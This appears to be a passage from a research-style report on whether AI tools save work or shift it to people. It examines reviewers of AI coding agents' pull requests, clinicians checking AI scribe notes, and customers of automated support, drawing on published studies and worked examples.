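Mazloomzadeh and colleagues matched 2,275 merged pull requests from agents with the same number from people. The agents' changes were about as likely as people's to introduce bugs, or less likely, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. The study covered only Python projects, but it is a reason not to treat the 1.62 figure as a general rule.

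Long-term upkeep may fall more heavily on people. Sawada and colleagues, cited by Takerngsaksiri and colleagues, tracked 508 agent-generated files and found that people made 83.2% of the commits. Some of those commits were presumably ordinary development that the files would have needed even if people had written them.

### How much review agents' changes get

The work of checking code passes to maintainers only if they check it. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 agent pull requests from 2025. Of these, 61.4% had no recorded review, 22.7% had recorded reviews only from AI tools, and 15.9% had a recorded review that involved a person. Maintainers can read a change and merge it without leaving a comment, so the share that someone looked at must be higher than 15.9%.

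The contrast with human code largely disappears in projects where both agents and people contributed. People took part in reviewing 30.1% of the agents' pull requests and 30.8% of the human ones. They wrote fewer comments on the agents' pull requests, but more of those comments told an agent what to do, such as fix a failing check. The study's counts work out to 43 ordinary review comments and 17 such instructions per 100 agent pull requests, compared with 74 and about one per 100 human pull requests.

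Human review of agents' changes has since become more common. Agarwal and colleagues also traced the history of 2,860 GitHub projects up to February 2026. In mid-2025, more than half of merged agent pull requests had no human review. By February 2026 the share was about 12%, slightly below the 14% or so for human pull requests. The median time to merge an agent's change rose from about 20 minutes to two or three hours. This is elapsed time, and reviewers may have spent most of it on something else, but the increase is consistent with projects taking more care.

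The person who asked the agent for the change does much of this review. The table shows averages across projects for the whole period, including the early months when many agent changes went unreviewed.

| Who reviewed the merged change | Agents' pull requests | People's pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| No human | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author, or the person who ran the agent | 40.1% | 21.5% |
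| At least one other person | 25.4% | 48.0% |

Agarwal and colleagues point out that these GitHub data support opposite conclusions about whether agents' changes get more or less independent review than people's. They get less if the agent is a tool and the person running it is the author, but more if the agent is the author and that person is an independent reviewer. Either way, that person is the user, so in many projects the checking seems to stay with the user instead of passing to a colleague.

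When reviewers do discuss AI-generated code, they seem to need somewhat more back-and-forth. Rahman and colleagues cite a study by Zhong and colleagues of 278,790 review conversations, in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code than on human-written code. If review time rose in proportion, a half-hour review would take about three and a half minutes longer. For a reviewer whose queue has doubled, the additional pull requests add far more work than the extra rounds.

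### What makes a change reviewable

Two changes of the same quality can take very different amounts of work to review. Rahman and colleagues call a pull request reviewable if it gives the reviewer enough context and evidence, has a manageable scope, and has someone who will answer for it. A correct change may be hard to review because nobody explains why it is needed, while an unfinished one may be easy to review because its author says what is missing. They call the explaining and testing that a badly prepared pull request leaves to the reviewer "reviewability debt".

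They asked practitioners how likely they would be to accept various changes without further explanation, assuming the automated tests passed. The table gives the share who answered "likely" or "very likely".

| Kind of change | Written by a person | Written by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk cleanup | 86.2% | 73.6% |
| Documentation | 85.4% | 66.9% |
| Restructuring that should not alter behaviour | 52.3% | 19.7% |
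| Performance | 23.0% | 12.1% |
| Security-sensitive code | 8.4% | 5.4% |

The gap is widest for restructuring, where the changed program can pass its tests but behave differently in cases they don't cover. Reviewers want an explanation of security-sensitive code whether a person or an AI wrote it. The questions probably exaggerate the gaps, because the question about AI always came second and emphasized human explanation more.

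The most common reason for putting off an AI-authored pull request was a vague or generic description, which 65% of respondents selected. About half selected very large changes that the author had not split up, and the same share selected missing tests. When assessing newcomers, 82% gave a lot of weight to a professional response to feedback and 81% to evidence of testing, but only 23% to an active GitHub profile. Since polish is no longer a sign of effort, reviewers look for signs that the person understands the change. These signs may not stay reliable for long, since a contributor can also have a chatbot answer the reviewer's questions.

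Some projects try to return some of this work to contributors through their policies. Rahman and colleagues cite research by Hora and Robbes, who found AI policies in 118 of 1,000 leading GitHub projects. Of these policies, 78% allowed AI-assisted contributions, 74% required human involvement and 51% required contributors to disclose their use of AI. LLVM, a set of tools for building programming languages, allows AI assistance but holds the contributor responsible for the result. Gentoo, a version of the Linux operating system, is among the projects that restrict or reject AI-generated contributions.

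Many practitioners wanted more specific rules. A third of the 171 usable suggestions asked for evidence suited to the type of change, such as a plan for undoing a database change that goes wrong. Another 17.5% asked for limits on volume, such as a cap on how many AI-authored pull requests one person can have open. Both kinds of rule would make authors do more before a maintainer starts reading, but someone would still have to enforce them.

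Stricter rules can also shut people out. In a later study of 281 policies, closing pull requests aggressively was the most common countermeasure. Yet only 12.6% of Rahman and colleagues' respondents said they would close a newcomer's pull request because it looked like unmodified AI output, while 55.6% would first ask the contributor to show that they understood it. The findings may differ because respondents wanted to sound welcoming, or because projects under heavy pressure don't have time for that conversation. In January 2026, cURL, a project that makes software for transferring data, ended its rewards for reporting security flaws, even for honest researchers, after a flood of AI-generated reports took up reviewers' time and yielded little of use.

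### Whether AI reviewers relieve maintainers

AI tools already do much of the reviewing. In the data from Duma and colleagues, they were the only reviewers for 59% of the agent pull requests that had any recorded review. This could reduce maintainers' work if they don't have to repeat the reviews.

GitHub released a public preview of an AI reviewer for Copilot in February 2025. The reviewer comments on possible bugs and suggests improvements, and a human maintainer still decides whether to merge the change. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (Xu, Medappa and Tunc, 2026) compared 689 maintainers who began using it with 1,902 who didn't. After adopting it, maintainers handled about 10% more pull requests, with about 14% more review comments on each.

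Pull requests from people jumped in the first month, then fell, eventually below the comparison group's level. Pull requests from bots kept rising. Nearly all of these bots follow fixed rules to do routine jobs, and AI agents accounted for only 1.7% of pull requests. The study therefore provides little evidence on whether an AI reviewer can handle a large volume of code from AI agents.

Human pull requests that Copilot reviewed merged slightly faster than all the pull requests it had not reviewed. At any given moment, an open one was about 4% more likely to merge. Bots' pull requests that Copilot reviewed were about 21% less likely to merge than the same comparison group. But most of that group apparently came from people, so the bots' pull requests might have merged more slowly even without Copilot's review.

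The 2026 study concludes that the AI reviewer adds to the maintenance burden, but it shows only that more pull requests arrived, not that maintainers spent more hours on them. If Copilot's comments cut the time per pull request by more than about 9%, handling 10% more of them would take less time in total. Some of the extra comments may also have been Copilot's own, which maintainers had to read but not write. Maintainers also chose when to start using the tool, and some may have started because they expected a busy month, which would help explain the early jump.

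### What would settle who pays

None of these studies recorded how long reviewers spent reviewing. They counted pull requests, comments, review rounds and days, any of which can rise while reviewing hours fall. The team experiment proposed to measure programmers' own time would fill part of this gap if it reported authors' and reviewers' hours separately. It would need to include time spent on rejected changes and on finding and reviewing later fixes, including those written by an agent. It should also separate changes checked only by the person who ran the agent from those that went to a colleague for review.

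Open-source projects cannot control whether strangers use AI, so they need a different experiment. A group of projects could randomly choose which AI-assisted pull requests need an explanation and evidence of testing before anyone reviews them. Authors and maintainers would both log their time. If the rule saved maintainers more time than it took authors, the missing preparation had been creating extra work. If the two amounts were equal, the rule would only move the work back to authors, which a project short of maintainers might still want.

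Total reviewing time matters as well as the time per change, because a larger number of useful changes requires more reviewing even if no single review gets harder. A company could have its programmers use some of the time they saved to review code. A volunteer project can't reassign the strangers who send it code, so it would have to find more maintainers, turn away good work or let the queue of unreviewed changes grow.

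## Whether AI scribes save clinicians' time, and what is left to check

The clinician who signs a draft clinical note is usually the only person who reads it, whereas AI-written code may get a second reader before it is added to a project.

### From recording to signature

*Subjective and Objective Impacts of Ambulatory AI Scribes* (2026), a study of 310 physicians at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), describes a typical workflow. The physician asks the patient and anyone else in the room for consent, then starts recording on a phone. Soon after the recording ends, a draft note appears in the patient's electronic health record. The physician reviews, edits and signs it.

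An AI scribe writes much of the note, so the clinician has somewhat less to remember. The clinician still has to check and correct the note, and is responsible for its contents after signing it. It is less clear who is legally liable for a mistake. *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026), a report by the patient watchdog Healthwatch England, calls for clarity on the respective responsibilities of manufacturers, health services, clinicians and regulators.

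### Two randomized trials

Lukac, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, randomly assigned 238 outpatient physicians at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) to one of three groups for two months. One group could use Microsoft's DAX Copilot, one could use a rival scribe called Nabla, and one worked as usual.

UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* reports that Nabla users' average time per note fell by 41 seconds, from 4 minutes 30 seconds to 3 minutes 49 seconds. The control group's time also fell, by 18 seconds, so Nabla accounts for only about 23 of the 41 seconds. Nabla cut time per note by 9.5% relative to the control group (confidence interval 1.8% to 17.2%). DAX cut it by 1.7%, which could easily be chance.

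The saving was probably larger in visits where physicians used the scribe, because they used Nabla in only 29.5% of visits and DAX in 33.5%. If the averages cover all notes and Nabla's whole saving came from the visits where physicians used it, those notes took about 78 seconds less on average.

Physicians in both groups reported that the drafts "occasionally" contained clinically significant inaccuracies, on average. Omissions and wrong pronouns were the most common. These reports cover only the errors that physicians noticed. The trial recorded one mild adverse event.

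The second trial took place at UW Health, the University of Wisconsin's health system. Like the UCLA trial, it appeared in NEJM AI, although Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* names the New England Journal of Medicine in its text. The trial used a stepped-wedge design. All 66 clinicians eventually got a scribe made by the company Abridge, but they were randomly assigned to start in one of three waves, so those still waiting served as a comparison.

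Clinicians using the scribe spent about 22 fewer minutes a day on notes (confidence interval 10 to 33 minutes). UW Health's *New research shows ambient AI measurably improves health care practitioner well-being* reports a saving of 30 minutes. That matches the trial's estimate for after-hours work, but the after-hours estimate is less reliable because it lost statistical significance when the researchers removed the highest 3% of daily observations. Scores for exhaustion and interpersonal disengagement fell by 0.44 on a five-point scale.

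### Savings in routine use

*Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, 2026) followed 1,809 clinicians who got access to an AI scribe and 6,772 who did not, at five US academic health systems. The study compared how each group's use of time changed, which accounts for lasting differences between the groups. But at four of the five sites, clinicians chose whether to adopt the scribe, so other changes in their work may have affected the result.

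For every eight hours of scheduled patient time, clinicians who adopted an AI scribe spent 16 fewer minutes on documentation, or about 10% less. They also fitted in about one extra visit every two weeks. The 32% of adopters known to have used the scribe in at least half their visits saved 27 minutes. Heavier use may have produced the larger saving, but clinicians the scribe suits are also more likely to keep using it.

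Adopters' total time in the health record fell by 13.4 minutes, less than the 16 minutes they saved on documentation. Rotenstein and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have used some of the saved time for other work, such as reviewing documentation for accuracy or answering patients' messages. They did not measure how clinicians used that time, and the gap is small given the uncertainty in both figures.

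At Stanford's emergency department, some documentation moved to after the shift. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* (Preiksaitis, Alvarez and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,881 visits in which physicians used a scribe with 8,463 in which they didn't. Using the scribe saved 73 seconds of documentation per visit during the shift but added nine seconds afterwards, about an eighth of the saving. Physicians chose when to use the scribe and tended to use it for less urgent cases, but the saving remained after the researchers adjusted for urgency.

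*Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* (Harvey, Morita and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot with 79 clinicians in Hawaii. The pilot had no control group, and its logged times cover only clinicians who used the scribe for at least 60% of their notes. The table compares results for documentation with results for work outside normal hours, which each study defined slightly differently.

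| Study | Time on notes | Work outside normal hours |
|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin trial, from Consultant360 | 22 minutes less a day | 30 minutes less a day, but sensitive to outliers |
| Rotenstein and colleagues | 16 minutes less per 8 scheduled hours | 3 minutes less, not significant |
| Harvey and colleagues | 14 minutes less a day | 4 minutes less a day, not significant |
| Preiksaitis and colleagues | 73 seconds less per visit during the shift | 9 seconds more per visit |

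Together, these studies are good evidence that scribes reduce the time clinicians spend on notes, usually by a modest amount, but much weaker evidence that clinicians finish work earlier.

### Why small savings can bring relief

Rebecca Mishuris, senior author of the five-system study, says in Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use* that the time savings are "unlikely to fully account for changes in burnout" found in earlier research. The UCLA trial supports her view, since DAX users saved no measurable time, but their work exhaustion fell by 0.32 points on a scale from 0 to 4 compared with the control group, as did their task load.

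A likely explanation is that a scribe reduces mental effort even when it saves little time. A doctor who writes notes at the end of a clinic has to remember the details of every visit until then, and one who types during the visit must split attention between the patient and the screen. A draft leaves the first doctor with less to remember and the second with less to type. In Hawaii, clinicians' ratings of the mental demand of writing notes fell from 12.3 to 6.6 out of 20.

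Clinicians may mistake this relief for saved time, much as METR's programmers mistakenly believed AI had made them faster. In Hawaii, most clinicians reported saving hours a week outside the clinic, but heavy users' logged time fell by less than four minutes a day. At UCSF, 86.5% of surveyed physicians felt that the scribe had reduced their documentation time, but the savings they perceived were not significantly related to the change recorded in their logs.

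Clinicians in these studies knew whether they had a scribe, so some of the relief they reported may also come from enthusiasm for a new tool. The Hawaii pilot found no significant change in burnout itself.

### Whether the logs count checking

Most of these times come from activity logs in the health record, which only partly count checking. UCSF's measure of documentation time includes reading and editing notes as well as writing them. But both UCSF and Stanford used a type of log that, as Preiksaitis and colleagues explain, treats a user as inactive after five seconds without activity. A clinician who reads a draft for 30 seconds without touching the mouse or keyboard might therefore register only five seconds of work. Because typing is logged more fully than reading, these logs could exaggerate the saving when a scribe replaces one with the other. Signing a draft unread would show the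 largest saving, both in these logs and on Lijo's stopwatch.

*For the record*, a review of voice technology in clinical documentation, found few measures of editing work. It cites simulations in which clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft, as long as the Nabla group at UCLA had spent on a whole note before the trial. The settings differ, but careful editing could plausibly take up all the time a scribe saves.

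*Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department* suggests that checking takes less time. It estimates that reading all 248 of its drafts would take 3.1 hours, or 45 seconds each. If Nabla users had not been reading their drafts, a 45-second read would cut the 78-second saving to 33 seconds. However, clinicians in the emergency department added a median of 50 words per note, which takes about another minute to type.

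### Errors in the drafts

In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026), physicians at UC Davis Health rated 356 AI-drafted notes from their own visits in 2024. They found omissions in 18% of the drafts, invented content in 11.5%, and an error they thought could cause serious harm if left uncorrected in 5.3%. One draft falsely stated that the patient had diabetes, and another added an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain. The physicians reported no problems in 68% of the drafts.

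In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested three commercial scribes on the same 142 consultations, some recorded and some written for the study. AI models searched the 565 resulting notes for errors, and other AI reviewers then tried to refute each reported error. At least one error survived this process in 31.3% of the notes. One physician upheld 20 of the 21 surviving errors in a random sample, and an independent clinician upheld all 12 in another.

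Two of the scribes recorded physical examinations in telephone consultations, where none could have taken place. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer about allergies was inaudible, but the note recorded an aspirin allergy. A later clinician who believed the note might withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack.

The error rate depends on what counts as an error. When Fox and colleagues varied the standard of review in a sample, the share of notes with an error ranged from 28% to 97%. The scribes also had no access to patient records, and access might have prevented some mistakes. Excluding invented identities and dates lowers the main figure from 31.3% to 24.8%.

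### How the drafts compare with human notes

People make errors in notes too, so an AI scribe's error rate is hard to interpret without a comparison to human notes. Reddy and colleagues published the best-known comparison in Annals of Internal Medicine in April 2026. According to UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026), they gave recordings of five standardized primary care visits to 11 AI scribes and 18 human clinicians. Thirty raters, who did not know whether a person or an AI had written each note, scored the human notes higher for every visit. The Hospitalist reports an especially large gap for a patient with back pain, where human notes scored 43.8 out of 50 and AI notes scored 20.3.

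Some of the recordings were difficult. NEJM Clinician notes that two had accented speech, one had background noise, and in another the patient and clinician wore masks. The human note-takers also worked from recordings, so they didn't have to attend to a patient while writing or hurry to see the next one. Most important, the study compared people's notes with unedited AI drafts. It shows that the drafts need work, but not that the notes clinicians sign after using a scribe are worse than the ones they would have written without it.

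A much smaller comparison found the opposite. In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, AI notes scored 37.1 out of 40 and clinicians' notes 34.6 across 18 pairs of notes. The AI notes were more thorough and better organized, but slightly less accurate. Both studies used versions of the same rating scale. Fox and colleagues cite earlier research in which two ratings of the same emergency department notes on that scale hardly agreed.

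Fox and colleagues also cite a scribe vendor's study that found invented content in 31% of its AI notes and 20% of physicians' notes for the same visits. If those figures are right, invented content would still have appeared about two thirds as often if physicians had written the notes themselves.

### What clinicians change before signing

Much of clinicians' editing corrects the clinical content of AI drafts. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examined 713 edits in 200 notes. Tests, procedures and orders featured in 40% of the edits, medications in 27% and diagnoses in 26%, while only 7% involved tone or expressions of certainty. In one example, a clinician changed "one pump" of an epilepsy drug to 500 mg. The researchers sampled only notes that clinicians had edited, so the study cannot show how often drafts need correction.

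Harvey and colleagues report that 84% of notes needed edits to less than a quarter of their content. Clinicians estimated this figure, rather than it being measured by comparing drafts with signed versions, and their estimates covered only 494 notes, under 2% of those in the Hawaii pilot. The size of an edit is also a poor measure of the effort it took. A clinician can delete a false allergy in a second but has to read the whole note to find it. Omissions are harder to catch because the clinician has to remember what the draft left out.

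No study appears to have measured how often clinicians sign notes unread. Clinicians at UC Davis left 14.9% of 960 notes unedited, and clinicians in Hawaii said that 21.1% needed no edits, but they may have read those notes and found nothing to change. The UC Davis physicians found no problems in 68% of the drafts they rated, so they probably edited many acceptable drafts, which suggests that most of them were reading the drafts.

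However, averages may hide a careless minority. At UC Davis, one physician changed an average of 1.9% of the words and another changed 69.3%. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026) also identified a small group who edited very little, and found that specialty did not explain most of the differences between clinicians. Stanford's notes state that the clinician has reviewed the draft, even when the clinician has been careless.

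### Where missed errors go

Some errors reach patients, as in the cases from Healthwatch England that Stanciuc (2026) describes in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*. One test result read "null demyelination", meaning no sign of a type of nerve damage found in multiple sclerosis. The scribe dropped "null", which left the patient with a false diagnosis. Another scribe recorded a drug with a similar name to the one prescribed, and a third left out an instruction to seek a repeat prescription for migraine medication.

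In several cases the patient did the last check, noticing an error that the professional had missed. One patient who spotted a misdiagnosis was a healthcare professional, and most patients are less able to recognise one. Healthwatch England gathered 44 accounts from people who chose to respond, so the accounts show that such errors happen but not how often. Healthwatch England also says it is unclear whether scribes produce more or fewer inaccuracies than clinicians writing their own notes.

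Requiring clinicians to review the output doesn't guarantee that they catch its errors. Fortune (2025) reported on a related NHS tool that summarizes patient records. A false diagnosis entered a patient's record even though a clinician was supposed to review the tool's output first.

Medical coders, who assign the billing codes for a visit, may have less to correct. In the Wisconsin trial, professional coders found the diagnosis codes more accurate with the scribe. Clinicians can still spend time getting a note ready for billing. In *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, clinicians whose notes faced more billing and legal scrutiny and required more complex reasoning reported spending more effort on corrections.

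The next clinician has to read the note and may rely on it. Notes became 7% longer in the Hawaii pilot but were shorter with the scribe at Stanford, so it is unclear whether scribes give later readers more to read. None of the trials or cohort studies above measured how long later readers spent reading the notes or resolving errors in them.

### Seconds saved against one missed error

Suppose a clinician misses a false aspirin allergy in an AI-drafted note, and staff later spend two hours questioning the entry, contacting the patient, changing the record and telling other services that received it. At 78 seconds saved per note, those two hours cancel the savings from about 92 notes.

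If 5.3% of drafts contain a potentially serious error, as at UC Davis, those 92 drafts contain about five. Missing one would cancel the time saved, so clinicians would have to catch about four in five to avoid losing time overall. *For the record* cites evidence that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. If clinicians caught the same proportion of errors in AI drafts, nearly nine in ten, they would keep about 40% of the time saved.

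This example makes the scribe look worse than it is if clinicians would have made some equally serious errors themselves, or if many missed errors never take up anyone's time. But staff time doesn't measure the harm to a patient who goes without aspirin during a heart attack.

### Auditing the notes clinicians sign

A trial that audited signed notes instead of drafts would show which errors clinicians miss. It would randomly assign clinic sessions to use an AI scribe or not, and record the visits in both groups with patients' consent. Auditors who didn't know how each note had been written would check it against the recording, using the same standard for both groups. The auditors would need to work quickly or arrange longer storage, since Abridge deleted the Hawaii recordings after 30 days.

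The audit would have to be large because serious errors are uncommon. If 2% of signed notes written without a scribe and 3% of those written with a scribe contained a serious error, auditors would need about 3,800 notes in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would need more if some clinicians made many more errors than others.

Observers could time the work directly, including the silent reading that logs may miss. *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients* used this approach with nine clinicians in 169 consultations, with and without a scribe. A larger trial could also track the hours that coders, later clinicians and other staff spend correcting notes, and the errors that patients report.

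Researchers could measure how many errors clinicians catch by planting errors in drafts, as *Looks Fine to Me* did with code. Simulated visits would avoid putting real patients at risk.

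## Whether automated customer service makes customers do the work

Customers who contact a company for help often have no say in whether AI handles their request, and the company doesn't pay for their time. Some companies give AI to the employees who answer customers, and those employees read its suggestions and decide what to send. Others let a chatbot answer customers directly, so customers have to find out for themselves whether the answer is right.

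### AI that helps a human agent

In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied 5,172 agents who gave technical support by chat to small businesses in the United States. Most of the agents worked in the Philippines, for a large software company or its contractors. A tool built on GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, monitored each chat and suggested replies and links to technical documents. Only the agents saw the suggestions, which they could edit or ignore.

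The company had few trainers and a limited budget, so it introduced the tool gradually, mostly in the autumn and winter of 2020–21. Agents on the same team therefore started at different times, which let the researchers compare those who had the tool with those who didn't yet. Managers decided who started when, so this was not a randomized trial. In an earlier pilot, the company randomly gave the tool to about half of a group of roughly 50 workers, and the pilot's results were similar to the main study's.

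| Measure | Average before AI | Change with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Problems resolved per hour | 1.97 | +0.30 (15%) |
| Length of a chat | 43 minutes | −3.7 minutes |
| Chats handled per hour | 2.4 | +0.37 |
| Share of chats resolved | 82% | +1.3 percentage points, not significant |
| Net promoter score | 80 | −0.12, effectively no change |

The net promoter score is the percentage of customers who would recommend the agent minus the percentage who wouldn't.

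These figures include the time agents spent checking the tool's suggestions, because agents read and edited them during the chats. Agents typically used 38% of the suggestions. Customers also saved time, about 74,000 hours in total if each of the 1.2 million chats handled with the tool was 3.7 minutes shorter. They asked to speak to a manager almost 25% less often. None of the main measures includes the time customers spent waiting for an agent to become free.

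The least skilled fifth of agents gained most, resolving 36% more problems per hour, while the most skilled fifth showed no significant change. New agents with the tool reached 2.5 resolutions per hour after two months, while those without it took eight to ten months. The less skilled agents probably gained more because the tool's developers gave extra weight to top performers' chats when they trained it, so it passed those agents' methods on to everyone else. Agents also seem to have retained some of what they learned. When the tool broke down, those who had used it for a few months still handled chats faster than they had before using it, though breakdowns were rare and the estimates are imprecise.

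For the most skilled agents, resolution rates and customer satisfaction fell slightly. Yet these agents followed more suggestions over time, as others did. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that they may have accepted adequate replies instead of taking the time to write better ones. As a result, some of their customers may have had to come back.

On average, though, this use of AI removed work. The company's agents and its customers both spent less time on each problem, with no measurable loss of quality. The study covers one company with a fairly stable product, and the model is now very old. Customers' waiting times would depend on how the company used the time it saved. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that it could have handled the same number of problems with 12% fewer working hours. If it had cut those hours, customers might have waited as long as before.

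### What companies count when a chatbot answers

When a chatbot deals with customers directly, the company can easily count the calls its agents no longer take, but has more difficulty finding out what happened to the customers.

| Measure | What it counts | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Deflection | Contacts that never reach a human agent | Whether anyone solved the problem |
| Containment | Conversations that start and end with the automated system | Customers who gave up or tried another channel |
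| Resolution | Conversations that the company treats as solved | Customers who left without saying the answer was wrong |
| Repeat contact | Customers who come back within a set time | Customers who come back later, or in a way the system can't match |
| Customer effort | How easy customers say it was to get help | Customers who don't answer the survey |

A company can count a conversation as resolved without the customer confirming that it was. The software company Intercom sells an AI customer service agent called Fin, and Fin's *Reporting metrics & attributes* defines two kinds of resolution. A resolution is confirmed if the customer replies with something like "Ok thanks", and assumed if the customer leaves after an answer without asking for a person or replying negatively. Fin's deflection rate is broader, since it also includes customers who left before getting an answer or after reacting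 negatively to one.

A customer's silence is often a good sign, since someone who has just learned how to reset a password has little reason to write back. But unhappy customers also stay silent. According to Qualtrics' *AI-Powered Customer Service Fails at Four Times the Rate of Other Tasks* (2025), 30% of consumers tell nobody about a bad experience with a company, and only 29% tell the company directly.

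The definition also affects what companies pay, because Intercom charges for resolutions. In the forum thread *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*, the user bosbeest asked for a better rule. Intercom replied that it bills for a resolution when the customer gets an answer and doesn't ask for more help. An employee's follow-up message does not cancel the charge.

Another provider, Zendesk, introduced a stricter definition of a resolution in May 2026. Once a customer has been silent for 72 hours, Zendesk uses a language model to assess from the conversation whether the chatbot dealt with the request. If it did, Zendesk counts a verified resolution. If not, the conversation is only "contained" and doesn't use up any of the resolutions the client company has paid for. Under Zendesk's 2024 rules, some automatic email replies counted as resolutions without this check if the customer didn't respond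 within 72 hours.

The model's check should catch conversations that plainly didn't solve the customer's problem. It can't catch an answer that reads well but fails when the customer tries it, because the model has only the text of the conversation. Fin's *Resolution Rate vs. Deflection Rate* also warns of "an inherent conflict of interest" when a vendor's AI grades the vendor's own work, especially if the grade affects the bill. The page then recommends Fin's own AI-generated quality score, which is open to a similar objection.

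Repeat contacts could expose some of these mistakes. Fin reports how often a customer starts a new conversation within 24, 48 or 72 hours of a resolution. However, a user of Intercom's forum pointed out in August 2026 that Intercom stops counting a resolution if the customer reopens the same conversation, but not if the customer emails three days later or phones.

### How 100 contacts can look like a success

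Suppose 100 customers contact a bank. If they all phone, each waits five minutes and talks to an agent for seven, so together they spend 20 hours. The bank then puts a chatbot in front of the phone line. Customers who try the chatbot and still end up on the phone spend five minutes in the chat, wait five minutes and talk for ten, because they have to explain the problem again.

| What happens | Customers | Minutes each | Total minutes | Deflected? | Resolved, by Fin's definition? |
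|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot solves the problem | 50 | 3 | 150 | Yes | Yes |
| The answer fails, and the customer leaves silently and phones later | 15 | 20 | 300 | Yes | Yes |
| The answer fails, and the customer leaves silently and finds a solution alone | 10 | 60 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| The customer objects to the answer, then gives up | 5 | 10 | 50 | Yes | No |
| The customer asks for a person | 20 | 20 | 400 | No | No |

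The chatbot solves half the problems, but the bank can report a deflection rate of 80% and a resolution rate of 75%. The bank will count 13% of all conversations as repeat contacts if its system matches the 15 later phone calls to the earlier chats, and none if it doesn't.

Customers now spend 25 hours instead of 20, and five customers still have their problem. The bank's agents spend just under six hours on the phone instead of nearly twelve. The chatbot has saved only 50 minutes of customers' and agents' combined time. Most of the hours the bank saved have become work for its customers, as happened with the self-checkout tills that Coyle describes.

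The ten people who solved their problem themselves account for 40% of the customers' time. If the chatbot had passed them to an agent after five minutes, customers would have spent about 18 hours in total, less than they did without a chatbot. The bank would still have saved more than four hours of its agents' time, but its deflection rate would have fallen to 70% and its resolution rate to 65%. A manager with a deflection target would have a reason to reject the change, even though it would save customers time and the bank money.

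The numbers are invented, so they show only that scores can be good even when customers lose time. Whether customers lose time in practice depends on how many of them fit each row.

### What customers report

Surveys give some idea of how often chatbots fail customers, but not of how much time those customers lose. Qualtrics surveyed more than 20,000 consumers in 14 countries in the third quarter of 2025, with samples that reflected each country's mix of gender, age and income. Nearly one in five of those who had used AI for customer service saw no benefit, almost four times the rate for AI use in general. Consumers also ranked customer service among the worst uses of AI for saving time.

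Qualtrics calls the one in five who saw no benefit a "failure rate", but more than four in five saw some benefit. A person can still like being able to contact a company at midnight and lose time overall. Qualtrics sells AI customer service agents, so it profits if companies decide that their current ones aren't good enough.

The research and advisory firm Gartner (2026) surveyed 3,566 individual and business customers in February and March 2026. They were about three times as likely to use an outside AI tool as a company's own chatbot when trying to resolve a problem. Use of outside tools had nearly doubled in a year, while use of company chatbots had not changed measurably since 2022.

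In a later release from the same survey, Gartner reports that 49% of customers would have been willing to use a chatbot, but only 7% had used one in their most recent dealings with customer service. Only 27% said they would try a chatbot again after a bad experience. Eric Keller, a Gartner analyst, attributes the low use to earlier failures, such as generic answers or difficulty reaching a person. That is plausible, but some customers who didn't use a chatbot may not have had one available, and people may not act as they say they would after a bad experience.

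Two more surveys got different results on whether AI solves customers' problems, but they asked different questions. ITPro's *Your customers aren't keen on that customer service chatbot you introduced* reports that 88% of customers in a study by Gladly and Wakefield Research had their issue resolved. In a YouGov survey for Pega, half of the respondents said they rarely or never got a successful outcome from AI alone. Gladly's figure includes customers whom the AI passed to a person, so it could be high even if the AI often failed. It also doesn't show how long it took to resolve the issues, and only 22% said the experience made them prefer the company. Gladly and Pega both sell customer service software.

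How customers rate digital service seems to depend heavily on the kind of request. Bain's *When Bots Say No, Customers Don't Let Go* (2025) reports net promoter scores from US banking and telecommunications customers. Simple tasks done digitally, such as ordering cheques, generally scored between 40 and 50, while complex ones sometimes scored near or below zero. The scores cover apps and websites as well as chatbots, so they don't isolate the effect of AI.

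Bain, a consultancy that sells these scores, also argues that customers are less willing to accept a refusal from a machine than from a person. A customer who wants a fee reversed may eventually accept a human supervisor's refusal, but will usually contact a person after a chatbot refuses. If so, even a correct answer from a chatbot can lead to a second contact, which takes up the customer's time and an agent's. Bain expects customers to become more accepting of chatbots' refusals if human agents keep giving them the same answer.

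### What customers gain from automation

A chatbot can answer thousands of people at once. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1609 (Zbur)* (2026), an analysis of a bill on chatbots, acknowledges that chatbots handle routine questions "quickly, cheaply, and around-the-clock". It also describes the "chatbot purgatory" of endless automated replies, which can especially harm people with urgent problems such as a disputed debt.

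Whether a chatbot saves customers time can depend on how long the phone queue is. If callers to the imaginary bank had to wait 20 minutes instead of five, 100 customers would spend 45 hours without the chatbot and about 34 with it. With the same mix of outcomes, the chatbot saves customers time whenever the wait is longer than about ten minutes. The saving could be larger, because a chatbot that takes half the calls should also shorten the queue for everyone else, unless the company responds by cutting staff.

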